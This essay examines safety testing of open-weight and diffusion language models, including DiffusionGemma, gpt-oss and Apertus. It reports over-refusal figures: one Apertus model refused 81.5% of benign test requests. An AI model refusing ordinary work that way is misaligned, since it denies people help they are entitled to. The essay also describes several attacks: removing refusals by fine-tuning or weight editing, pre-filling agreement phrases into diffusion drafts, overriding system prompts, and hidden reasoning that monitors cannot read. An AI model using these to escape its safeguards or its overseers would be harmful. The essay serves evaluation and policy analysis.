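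On the model card, the public page that describes the model, Google states that DiffusionGemma undergoes the same safety evaluations as its proprietary Gemini models. These included both automated and human tests. The card lists five kinds of content that Google's policies aim to prevent:

- child sexual abuse material
- dangerous content, such as promoting suicide or giving instructions for real-world harm
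- sexually explicit content
- hate speech
- harassment

Google ran the tests without safety filters, which makes sense because people will download the model without them. It reports "minimal policy violations" and a significant improvement over Gemma 3, with few unjustified refusals.

The card gives no figures to support this, such as how many requests Google tried or how many succeeded, and does not say who judged the answers. It reports mathematics and coding scores to a tenth of a percentage point and names the sampler that produced them, but it names no sampler for the safety tests. It also describes no test with planted text or an unusual number of passes. The card refers to results "across all model sizes", although DiffusionGemma comes in only one size. Google may have reused wording from the Gemma 4 family, in which case readers cannot tell which results concern the diffusion model.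 NVIDIA's page for DiffusionGemma marks the collection and labelling of the testing data "Undisclosed".

Google presents the match with Gemini as a reason for confidence. Advocates of architecture-specific testing would see it as the problem, because an evaluation that suits models that write one token at a time may omit the attacks that matter most for diffusion models.

A general phrase like "minimal policy violations" can also hide large differences between categories. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* found that Gemma 4's attack success rate was at or near zero in four categories but 52.8% for misinformation. Misinformation is not among the five kinds of content listed on DiffusionGemma's card.

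The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, which followed in August, compares the model with others on 20 capability benchmarks but has no section on safety testing. It lists five known limitations, such as occasional stuttering ("the the the"), but none concerns refusals.

### The test that Google did design for diffusion

Google did examine one safety question specific to the new design: whether people can still follow the model's reasoning. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it answers. An autoregressive model has to put long reasoning into words, because words are all it carries from one step to the next. DiffusionGemma carries both its draft and a set of vectors from pass to pass. These vectors are lists of numbers that encode its previous guesses, and nobody can read them directly.

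*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit on how long a chain of computation DiffusionGemma could carry out without producing anything readable. At the maximum of 48 passes, that limit is 28.6 times Gemma 4's. If people could read what the model carries between passes, the ratio would fall to 1.1.

Researchers stripped DiffusionGemma's vectors down to the words the model gave a probability above 3%. Its scores on coding, mathematics and science held up, so it did not need the rest. Most of the words that were kept were guesses at the final text or close in meaning to it. The researchers then ran a published set of monitoring tests, and DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4.

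DiffusionGemma also showed behaviour that an autoregressive model cannot produce. It was asked to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In one run it wrote the 3, used it to work out the next numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold". Someone reading the finished answer would not see the 3 that the later numbers depended on.

This is the best example so far of what architecture-specific testing can do, and the result was mostly good news for the developer. A tester who knew only the first ratio might have judged the model far too opaque to monitor. Engels and colleagues warn that their result depends on details of DiffusionGemma's design and training, so a later diffusion model could do worse. Their summary, *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* (2026), recommends that developers run such audits on new architectures that do more of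 their reasoning in unreadable form.

But the audit measured transparency, not whether the model refuses harmful requests. The paper also describes DiffusionGemma as "newly released", so the public could read the findings only after the weights were out, regardless of when the team did the work.

### Tests that outsiders cannot see

The strongest objection to using DiffusionGemma as an example is that a model card can omit tests that were run. DiffusionGemma's card, for instance, does not mention the transparency audit. Google may also have tested refusals against planted text and kept the results private, perhaps to avoid teaching attackers the method. Neither the card nor the technical report rules this out, so it would be wrong to claim that Google did no such testing.

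Outside developers can rely on safety tests only if the results are published. Google's model card encourages developers to add safeguards that suit their own products, and for that they need to know where the model's own safeguards fail. For example, a clinic that builds a patient helpline on DiffusionGemma might cut the maximum number of passes from 48 to 8 to make it faster. It would then need published results showing whether the model still refuses harmful requests at 8 passes.

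Publication also lets readers check a developer's summary against the evidence. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* cites Engels and colleagues to support its claim that the model preserves its "algorithmic transparency", meaning that people can reconstruct how it reached an answer. But Engels and colleagues concluded in their published audit that DiffusionGemma is less transparent in this sense than comparable autoregressive models.

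This reply supports a duty to publish test results at least as strongly as a duty to run new tests. A developer could meet much of the duty to publish by reporting the sampler settings, the types of attack and the success rates, without the exact prompts. Outsiders can also test the model once they have the weights, but by then attackers have them too.

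## The case for testing the model with its safeguards removed

If someone can get a copy of a diffusion model that no longer refuses anything, they don't need to plant sentences in its drafts. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defending open-weight models, reports that people publish versions without refusals within days of nearly every popular release.

Because attackers can remove an open-weight model's refusals, the important question is arguably what the model can do without them, whether it is a transformer, a diffusion model or a hybrid. A weak refusal does little harm if the model knows too little to help with a biological attack, and even a strong one gives little protection if the model knows enough, because attackers will remove it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, argue that nobody can fully assess the risks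 of an open-weight model without testing it under tampering. On this view, a developer with a limited budget would run this kind of test first and spend less on looking for new ways round the refusals.

### Four conditions for testing one model

Readers can learn little from a safety score unless they know which safeguards were in place during the test. Suppose a tester asks one model the same 100 dangerous biology questions under four conditions. The numbers in this table are invented.

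| Condition | What the tester changes | Questions answered | Answered correctly | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As served | Nothing | 1 | 0 | What a customer of the hosted service can get |
| Without service-side filters | Switches off the provider's filters | 6 | 2 | How well the refusals in the weights hold |
| With refusals removed | Also trains or edits the refusals out of the weights | 98 | 30 | What the model can already do |
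| Trained further for harm | Also trains the model on the dangerous task, often with tools such as web search | 98 | 41 | What a skilled attacker could turn the model into |

The model went from 2 correct answers to 30 mostly because it stopped refusing questions it could already answer. New training accounts for 11 of the 28 additional correct answers. A developer who stopped after switching off the filters, as DeepSeek's policy allows, would report 2 correct answers for a model that can give 30.

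The result of further training also depends on which attacker the tester assumes, since a well-funded team can do far more than one person at home. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, proposes that developers first specify the attacker by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of 12 frontier developers and found that many used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them. Two developers can both report that they tested for misuse but assume quite different attackers, as the tests of gpt-oss and Apertus show.

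### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the best-documented test of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, good training infrastructure and at least $1 million for computing time. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train gpt-oss considerably further.

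The team used the larger gpt-oss model, which has 120 billion parameters. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, and its general abilities held up. They then trained one version for biology, with web browsing and specialist material, and another for cybersecurity, with practice hacking challenges. They left out AI self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they judged gpt-oss to be far from the danger level.

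The comparison models were three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) in biology, and OpenAI's closed model o3 in both areas. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

The biology results show that refusals can hide much of what a model is able to do. Human experts score about 20% on one test of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version trained for biology did better than the experts. That version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one biology test and scored lower on the others. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran its own tests and found the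 trained version about level with o3 on average, and three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

In cybersecurity, gpt-oss never refused the test tasks, so removing its refusals made no difference. Further training raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, but by less than the margin of error. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. They failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. A tester with only the released model would have badly underestimated its ability in biology but judged its cybersecurity ability roughly correctly.

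Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability of open-weight models but would not advance it significantly. They trained gpt-oss for harm but not the rival open-weight models, which would probably have scored higher with the same training, so the comparison if anything overstated the marginal risk of gpt-oss. However, they may have underestimated its absolute capability, because they used fairly small training sets and simple tools.

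OpenAI was also judging its own product, though it asked outsiders to review the method. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked as most urgent. It declined to use stronger supporting software in every test, saying the expected gains were small.

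These results are for a model from August 2025 and shouldn't be applied to the much stronger open-weight models released since. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued at the same pace.

### A more modest test of Apertus 1.5

Universities and public research centres can also test models this way. Apertus 1.5, released in October 2026, is a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, developed mainly by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes a manual safety evaluation that could have blocked the release. The team made a version of every candidate model with its refusals edited out and gave outside evaluators access to these versions.

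The evaluators included Spiez Lab, a Swiss government laboratory, for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and the security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland for hacking. The main results were:

- **Weapons:** without refusals, the models produced realistic-looking recipes, but none was complete enough to follow at home or added anything to what is on the web.
- **Military and insurgent uses:** the models gave no useful information in the cases tested, with or without refusals.
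- **Hacking:** Orange Cyberdefense found the models of limited use to an attacker, and well below other common open-weight models.
- **Sexual abuse, including of children:** without refusals, the models complied no more readily than similar versions of other models that anyone can already download.

Xu and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker than OpenAI did. For weapons, they considered a moderately sophisticated person working at home who only sends prompts to the model. They left biological weapons out of this scenario because making them takes specialised equipment, and nuclear weapons because the components are hard to obtain. They also did not train the models further to make them more harmful. The results therefore show what the models could already do for an amateur, and a funded team might be able to do more with them.

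That may be a sensible limit for models of this size. Xu and colleagues say the main defence against malicious use of Apertus is its limited capability, not its refusals. In one standard test, the smaller model complied with 1.3% of plain harmful requests and 31.5% of those with human-written jailbreaks. Outsiders cannot fully check the weapons results because the team withheld its test criteria in case they helped attackers, though it offers the full review on request.

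### How the gap grows with model size

The tests of gpt-oss and Apertus concern a few models each, so they say little about how the problem changes as models grow. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, studied this directly and published software that lets developers repeat the measurement. They estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

E = A × C,

where A is its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects and C is the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is E after removing the safeguards minus E before.

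In biology tests of Llama-3 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, accuracy rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. But most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%.

To see what this does to the gap, suppose that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest model:

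- Smallest model: 0.55 × 0.95 − 0.55 × 0.05 ≈ 0.50
- Largest model: 0.85 × 0.95 − 0.85 × 0.05 ≈ 0.77

With safeguards in place, the two models look almost equally harmless, scoring about 0.03 and 0.04. The larger model's extra knowledge shows up only after the refusals are removed. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in both Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, although one 70-billion-parameter Llama model complied much more often than the others even before its safeguards were removed. A developer who tests only the released version could therefore publish a series of increasingly dangerous models and see nearly the same low score each time.

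The formula is crude, as its authors acknowledge. A model that knew nothing but always complied would still have an E of 0.25, because guessing at random among four options gets 25% of the questions right. Picking the right option is also much easier than writing instructions that work. The measure is more useful for comparing versions of one model than for judging whether any of them could help someone carry out an attack.

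### Who has published such tests

Casper and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They also examined the documentation of ten popular language model families released between January and October 2025, each from a different organisation, and found tests under tampering reported only in the gpt-oss documentation. The other nine families included LLaDA (a diffusion model) and Nemotron Nano (a hybrid). The researchers point out that a developer may have run such tests without reporting them.

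Apertus has since become a second published example of testing without refusals, so OpenAI is no longer the only developer to have done this. Apertus doesn't contradict the narrower claim, because its developers didn't train it for harm or build it to compete with the strongest open-weight models. The claim is less certain for the large releases of 2026, because the survey of documentation ends before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, whose developers may have published a comparable test.

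### Why refusals still matter

Testing a model's refusals is still useful even though attackers can easily remove them, because many people who use an open-weight model never have access to its weights. A patient typing into a clinic's helpline, for example, cannot retrain the model or change its sampler. Unless the clinic adds its own filters, the model's refusals are the patient's only protection against a harmful answer.

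OpenAI also tested gpt-oss with these users in mind. The larger model avoided unsafe answers to known jailbreaks about 98 to 99% of the time, much like OpenAI's closed model o4-mini. It did less well when users tried to override the instructions a product's builder had written for it. In one test, those instructions barred the model from saying "access granted" unless the user met a secret condition. The larger gpt-oss model resisted 78% of attempts, the smaller one 64%, and o4-mini 92%. A clinic that relies on written instructions to keep its helpline safe needs these results, which a test with the refusals removed would not provide.

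Refusal tests can also show that a model refuses too much. On a set of requests designed to measure this, the smaller Apertus model refused 3.6% after an early stage of training and 81.5% by the end. Some of those requests deserved a refusal, as Xu and colleagues note, but a product built on such a model could frustrate many ordinary users.

Some businesses that have a model's weights still want its refusals to work. A clinic might fine-tune a model on its own harmless records and accidentally weaken the refusals, leaving patients with less protection than the original developer's tests suggested. Dombrowski and colleagues include harmless training data in their toolkit so that developers can check for this.

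The case for requiring diffusion-specific jailbreak tests before release is weaker when weight holders and product users are considered separately. Planting text in an unfinished answer requires control over the draft. People who hold the weights have that control, but for a popular model they can download a copy with refusals removed. Most product users can't control the draft. One exception would be a writing tool that fills gaps between passages of the user's own text, because the user could write the words on both sides of the gap.

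Products are also easier to repair than published weights. If researchers discover a new attack on a diffusion model six months after its release, a clinic using the model can add a filter or switch to another one. The clinic can only do this if it hears about the attack and has someone who can act on it, which is a good reason to publish refusal test results but a weaker reason to delay a release.

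Diffusion-specific attacks would matter more for a capable model that few people use, because there may be no published version with the refusals removed. Planted text could then be the easiest method for an unskilled attacker.

### Whether the tests are neutral between architectures

Testing what a model can do without its refusals makes sense for any architecture, but the methods may work better on some architectures than on others. All three studies tested models that generate one token at a time, and their results don't show that the same methods would work on a diffusion model or a state-space hybrid.

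The first problem could come when the tester tries to remove the model's refusals. One of the toolkit's methods checks whether the model's most likely next token would begin a refusal, which naturally suits only models that write the start of a response first. If the method failed completely, the tester would at least notice, because the model would keep refusing.

Damage to the model is harder to spot. When Dombrowski and colleagues retrained Llama-3 models to remove refusals, answer quality on harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 percentage points, but multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. Their other method, editing the weights, caused no such loss. If only one method works on a new architecture, a tester might damage the model and mistake the damage for a lack of ability.

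Further training raises a similar difficulty. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with the system it had developed for its own reasoning models, so the team knew how to get good results from it. Few testers would have comparable experience with diffusion models. If a diffusion model learned little from training on a dangerous task, the tester could not immediately tell whether the cause was the model or the training method.

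The scoring method can also favour one design. The toolkit reads a model's answer to a multiple-choice question from the probabilities it gives to A, B, C and D as the first token. In a diffusion model these probabilities can change between passes, as they did in DiffusionGemma's arithmetic answer, so a score taken from the first draft could understate the model's ability. The sampler matters too, because DiffusionGemma did better at mathematics when it wrote one token at a time, and an attacker can choose whichever mode works better.

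All of these errors would make a model look less capable than it is, and developers treat a low score as evidence that publishing the weights is safe. Attackers will probably struggle with the new architecture too at release, but methods for training and prompting diffusion models will improve while the weights remain public. A score that was accurate at release could be too low for the same model a year later.

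A developer who tests without safeguards therefore still has some architecture-specific work to do, mostly checking that the methods bring out the model's full ability. If the model was converted from an existing one, the developer can compare it with the original. For example, Google could remove the refusals from both Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma and give them the same questions on harmless and dangerous biology. If DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4 on the harmless questions but much worse on the dangerous ones, the most likely explanation would be that some of its refusals remained.

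## The case against a special requirement before release

Comparing DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 can help check whether a test works, but it can also support the case against a special requirement. Gemma 4 was already public and is the more capable of the two. Opponents would argue that a new model shouldn't be held back for extra tests if it can do little that an older, downloadable model can't.

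Most of the opponents' arguments come from a wider dispute about open weights. In July 2026 Microsoft's website carried an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, including Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. The signers accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". The software developer Simon Willison, in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), reads the letter as an attempt to prevent a US ban or limits on open models. The signers don't discuss tests for particular architectures, so applying their arguments to such tests takes some interpretation.

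Both sides have commercial interests. None of the first 25 signers sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, though Google and OpenAI signed later. Anthropic, which responded to the letter by calling for mandatory testing, makes its money from closed models.

### What DiffusionGemma adds to Gemma 4

On its model card, Google compares the two models on 15 benchmarks, and DiffusionGemma does worse on 14 of them. These eight results are the most relevant to misuse:

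| Benchmark | What it tests | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 73.2% | 82.3% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Writing programs | 69.1% | 77.1% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 1429 | 1718 |
| Tau2 | Using tools to complete tasks | 56.2% | 68.2% |
| MedXPertQA MM | Medical questions with images | 49.0% | 58.1% |
| MRCR v2 | Finding details in a very long text | 32.0% | 44.1% |
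| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Very hard expert questions | 11.0% | 8.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with search | The same, with web search | 11.9% | 17.2% |

The gap in programming ratings is large enough that DiffusionGemma would be expected to finish ahead of Gemma 4 in about one contest in six. DiffusionGemma scores higher only on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, where both models get roughly nine questions in ten wrong. Gemma 4 leads on that exam when both can search the web.

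None of these benchmarks measures a dangerous skill directly. Still, a model that is weaker at science, programming and using tools is unlikely to be much better at planning an attack.

### How to work out marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. In symbols, if B is everything people can already use, m is the new model and R is the expected harm from one kind of misuse, then

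marginal risk = R(B + m) − R(B).

Nobody can measure R precisely, so Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for reasoning about it. Suppose the threat is a fraudster who wants to send thousands of scam emails, each tailored to its recipient:

1. Identify the threat, including the attacker's resources. This fraudster works alone and has one high-end chip.
2. Establish the risk without the new model. The fraudster can already download Gemma 4, remove its refusals and have it write the emails.
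3. List the existing defences. Email providers filter out many scam messages, whether a person or a model wrote them.
4. Look for evidence that the new model adds risk. DiffusionGemma is less capable overall, so its emails are unlikely to be more convincing. It is faster for a single user, but not in the large batches that someone writing thousands of emails could run on Gemma 4.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with any added risk. Filters that catch Gemma 4's emails would probably catch DiffusionGemma's too.
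6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. This analysis assumes that the fraudster can remove Gemma 4's refusals and doesn't need instant replies.

On those assumptions, the marginal risk is close to zero, but it could be higher for a different threat. In a cyberattack where each step depends on the last, the attacker can't run the steps in parallel, so DiffusionGemma's speed might help if the model is capable enough to carry them out.

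The method doesn't always favour open release. Kapoor and colleagues found low marginal risk from open models that search for software flaws, but considerable risk from those that make fake sexual images of real people. They also found the analysis incomplete in six of seven earlier studies of misuse, but said this did not make those studies wrong.

The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024 and rests on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Since then, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has seen, in two closed models in April 2026. In July it estimated that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in this area, according to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). Defenders can use that interval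 to prepare, but the 2024 finding is a poor guide to today's open-weight models.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot account for "unknown unknowns". This is a serious limitation for new architectures, because an analyst can't list an architecture-specific flaw in step 1 if nobody has looked for it. The definition also leaves out accidents. If a clinic runs DiffusionGemma with too few passes and a patient receives a harmful answer, the harm doesn't count because nobody has misused the model.

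### When small increases add up

The result also depends on what the baseline, B, includes. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that AI companies use marginal risk inconsistently and have no shared baseline. A company will usually find less added risk if it compares its model with a rival's latest release than if it compares the model with a web search.

If each model is compared only with those already available, small increases in risk can also add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises the risk by no more than 10% over existing models. Eight releases in a row that each raised it by the full 10% would more than double the risk (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls judging open releases this way a "slippery slope" and recommends also comparing a model with what people could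 do without AI. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether cumulative trends have changed the right threshold for release.

This is a good objection to using marginal risk alone, but it barely applies to DiffusionGemma. A model that is weaker than one already available adds almost nothing to total risk, however many similar models follow it. The risk accumulates through releases that make the best open-weight models more capable, and these may be ordinary transformers.

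### Small models as templates for large ones

Opponents can also argue that a new architecture usually appears first in a model too weak to be dangerous. DiffusionGemma uses only 3.8 billion of its parameters for any one token, and Mamba began at research scale. These are only two examples, but the pattern makes sense because few developers would risk the cost of training a very large model with an untried design.

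However, successful designs spread to larger models. Less than three years after the original Mamba, most of the layers in Kimi K3 used fixed-size memory. Developers who copy a successful design may also copy its training methods, including any weakness in the refusal training. Tse and colleagues add that when many products depend on a few open models, an unresolved flaw in one model can cause related failures across those products.

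Opponents could reply that regulators should wait until there is a large model to test, because a flaw does less harm in a weak model and researchers can study it there before anyone builds a strong one. This seems a sound argument against compulsory tests for small models, but it only works if somebody does that research. If nobody studies refusals in small diffusion models, no good test will be ready for the first powerful one.

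### Who would bear the burden

Small developers worry that compulsory testing would favour companies that can afford it. CaseMark, a small legal-technology company, runs about two thirds of its AI work on open-weight models, partly because lawyers must keep clients' information confidential. In *Why CaseMark signed the open weights letter*, its chief executive, Kveton (2026), asks who would decide which models need a test, who would run it and who would pay. A university group might not be able to fund a six-figure evaluation before publishing each version of its model. Kveton gives no source for that figure, but even a much lower cost could deter a group that publishes many experimental versions.

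Kveton was responding to Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wants compulsory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Amodei speaks favourably of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. This would address much of the complaint about cost, but it would not settle who sets the threshold.

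A rule triggered by architecture would require special tests from a university group trying a new design with one billion parameters, but not from a company releasing a far more powerful transformer. Kapoor and colleagues argue that policymakers need a strong justification to impose high compliance costs on open developers, and it is hard to see one for the university's model.

A 2025 California law suited large companies but not open projects. As Slater (2026) describes in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, it required operating system providers to ask for users' ages during account setup. Apple and Microsoft could do this easily, but volunteers maintain some versions of Linux, which may have no central accounts. After open-source groups objected, legislators revised the text to exempt anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, share and modify it.

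Slater concludes that duties should match what a developer knows and controls, not that open projects should be exempt from regulation. This principle is a much stronger argument against making developers monitor what people do with downloaded weights than against requiring tests before release, when the developer still controls the model and probably understands its sampler better than anyone else does.

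Leaving the matter to developers has not produced much testing either. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the evaluation criteria they propose for such models, and most met none.

Kveton would support a requirement if it came with published thresholds and evaluations, funding for administrators independent of the frontier labs, and a procedure an academic group could manage. Much of this opposition is therefore to a rule whose details are still unsettled.

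### Finding faults after release

The letter's signers argue that open weights improve safety because many more people can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Research on diffusion models gives this argument some of its best support. Xie and colleagues, for example, could run their experiments on refusals because LLaDA was released openly. If a regulator had held LLaDA back until suitable tests existed, it would have delayed the research needed to design them.

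But finding a flaw does not repair the copies people already have, and Bengio and colleagues note that companies building on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. Outside scrutiny makes people more likely to find a flaw, but it does not ensure that a well-meaning researcher finds it first.

Amodei also doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. He wants testing before release to settle such questions, whereas the signers prefer protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Waiting for a demonstration would be a poor policy for a harm as severe as a pandemic.

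Outsiders can sometimes examine a model before its public release, as vetted security partners did in Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3. A small group will miss some faults that thousands of users would find, but the developer can repair the faults it finds before anyone else has a copy. The delay is probably worthwhile for one of the strongest open-weight models, but it may not be for a weak experimental one.

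### Releases that move abroad

The letter's signers also warn that restrictions could "drive innovation overseas". They give no example of a testing rule that had this effect, but the worry is plausible because people can download a model published in another country. Many of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and Hedlin names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. A rule that bound only American developers would not cover Kimi K3, the largest of the hybrids. The EU's rules cover foreign companies that offer models there, but they can't stop someone elsewhere from downloading the weights.

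Hedlin argues that the United States should respond by building safer open-weight models, since Chinese models would spread even if it built none. The government would promise to pay American developers, probably tens of billions of dollars in total, for models that met set standards of performance and safety. Public agencies would give preference to secure American open-weight models that suited their needs. Closed labs could also sell open developers the right to train on their models' answers.

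The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, sets out a different bargain. Leading American labs want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security threats, including the theft of their models. In return for this "safe harbor", they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

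Both proposals come from people who want more open releases, yet both include safety conditions, and either could add a diffusion-specific test to them. A developer that refused the test would lose a payment or a legal protection but could still publish its model, so it would have less reason to move abroad than under a compulsory rule. But a developer with no interest in the payment or protection could skip the test, and Chinese developers would not be eligible for the payments.

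Amodei says that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on preventing biological attacks because it shares the danger. Hedlin expects an agreement to be easier if the United States and China both develop frontier open-weight models, because each would then be accepting limits on its own models. If the United States had no such models, China could see a proposal for shared safety rules as a pretext for holding back Chinese industry.

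## Do safeguards work the same way in diffusion language models?

The case for diffusion-specific tests rests on the claim that refusals fail differently in models that don't write from left to right. The evidence partly supports this claim. In both autoregressive and diffusion models, a refusal depends heavily on the words the model settles first. Autoregressive models always start with the opening words, but diffusion models can start anywhere in the answer, so their refusals can fail in more places.

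The main studies tested three small research models and their relatives, not DiffusionGemma. LLaDA, with 8 billion parameters, was trained as a diffusion model from the start. Dream, with 7 billion, began as the autoregressive model Qwen2.5. MMaDA handles images as well as text.

### Why the opening words matter in autoregressive models

Autoregressive models tend to refuse in stock phrases. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two such models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

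The researchers then tested the base versions of both models, which had no safety training. Base Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and base Gemma to 85.4%. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had presumably learned from ordinary text that a sentence that starts as a refusal usually continues as one.

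Safety training can therefore take the shortcut of changing only the first few words of a response, because the model tends to continue what it has begun. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how this tendency leads training towards the shortcut.

Qi and colleagues looked for the shortcut by comparing each trained model with its base version, one token at a time. If p(v) is the probability that the trained model gives to token v at some point in a harmful answer, and q(v) is the base model's probability, the difference between them is

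D = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v)),

summed over every possible token. D is zero if training changed nothing at that point. In both Llama-2 and Gemma, it was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

A model trained this way has little protection if its answer starts badly. When the researchers supplied the opening of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening got longer. Ordinary training rarely corrects this because people who write example answers don't naturally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse, and a model that learns from scores on its own answers almost never produces such a beginning. Qi and colleagues made models more robust by adding examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper from October, still describes current safety training as shallow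 in this sense, so the problem has outlasted the models of 2024.

### How a diffusion model writes a refusal

Suppose someone asks a masked diffusion model how to break into a neighbour's house. The model has eight blanks for its answer and four passes to fill them, so the sampler fixes two words in each pass.

1. The model reads the request and the blanks, and guesses a word for every blank. It is most confident about "sorry" in second place and "can't" in fifth.
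2. The sampler fixes those two words and discards the other guesses. The draft is now "___ sorry, ___ ___ can't ___ ___ ___".
3. The model reads the new draft and guesses again, using the words on both sides of each blank. "I'm" and "help" are now very likely, so the sampler fixes them.
4. Two more passes complete the sentence: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

The model's guess for blank i is the word v with the highest probability p(xᵢ = v | request, current draft). The sampler selects which guesses to keep and leaves the other positions blank until the next pass.

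A guess can change in every pass until the sampler fixes it. Yamabe and Sakuma explain that in the usual setup for LLaDA, a fixed word doesn't change again. If the first pass had fixed "Sure" instead of "sorry", the model would have had to fill in the rest of the response around it. DiffusionGemma can revise its draft, so it might recover from such a start, but it might also overwrite a refusal.

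For a given length of text, the model fixes more tokens at once when it uses fewer passes. Yamabe and Sakuma normally give LLaDA 128 passes for 128 tokens, so it fixes one token at a time. *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 32 passes for the same length, so the model fixes about four tokens per pass.

In practice, diffusion models use less of this freedom than they could. Xie and colleagues recorded the order in which LLaDA filled its blanks for 50 harmless and harmful prompts. It worked almost steadily from left to right, equally so for both kinds of prompt. Dream and MMaDA also tended strongly to work from left to right. This weakens the case for special tests, because a model that writes mostly from left to right may also fail mostly in the usual ways. But someone who controls the sampler can make the model write in another order.

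### Timing and position

A diffusion model can write any part of an answer first, whereas an autoregressive model writes from start to finish. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of when a word is written from the effect of where it appears. Before the first pass, they placed a short phrase at one of five points in a 128-token answer, so that the model treated it as already settled. The phrase was a refusal for base models and an agreement to help for safety-trained models. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that produced unsafe answers.

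| Where the phrase stands | Base LLaDA, refusal added | Trained LLaDA, agreement added | Base Dream, refusal added | Trained Dream, agreement added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 86.3 | 1.3 | 66.5 | 1.9 |
| At the start | 7.7 | 93.9 | 10.9 | 74.1 |
| One eighth of the way in | 16.6 | 71.9 | 24.6 | 31.6 |
| A quarter | 35.1 | 51.1 | 35.8 | 20.5 |
| Halfway | 35.5 | 38.3 | 48.6 | 5.1 |
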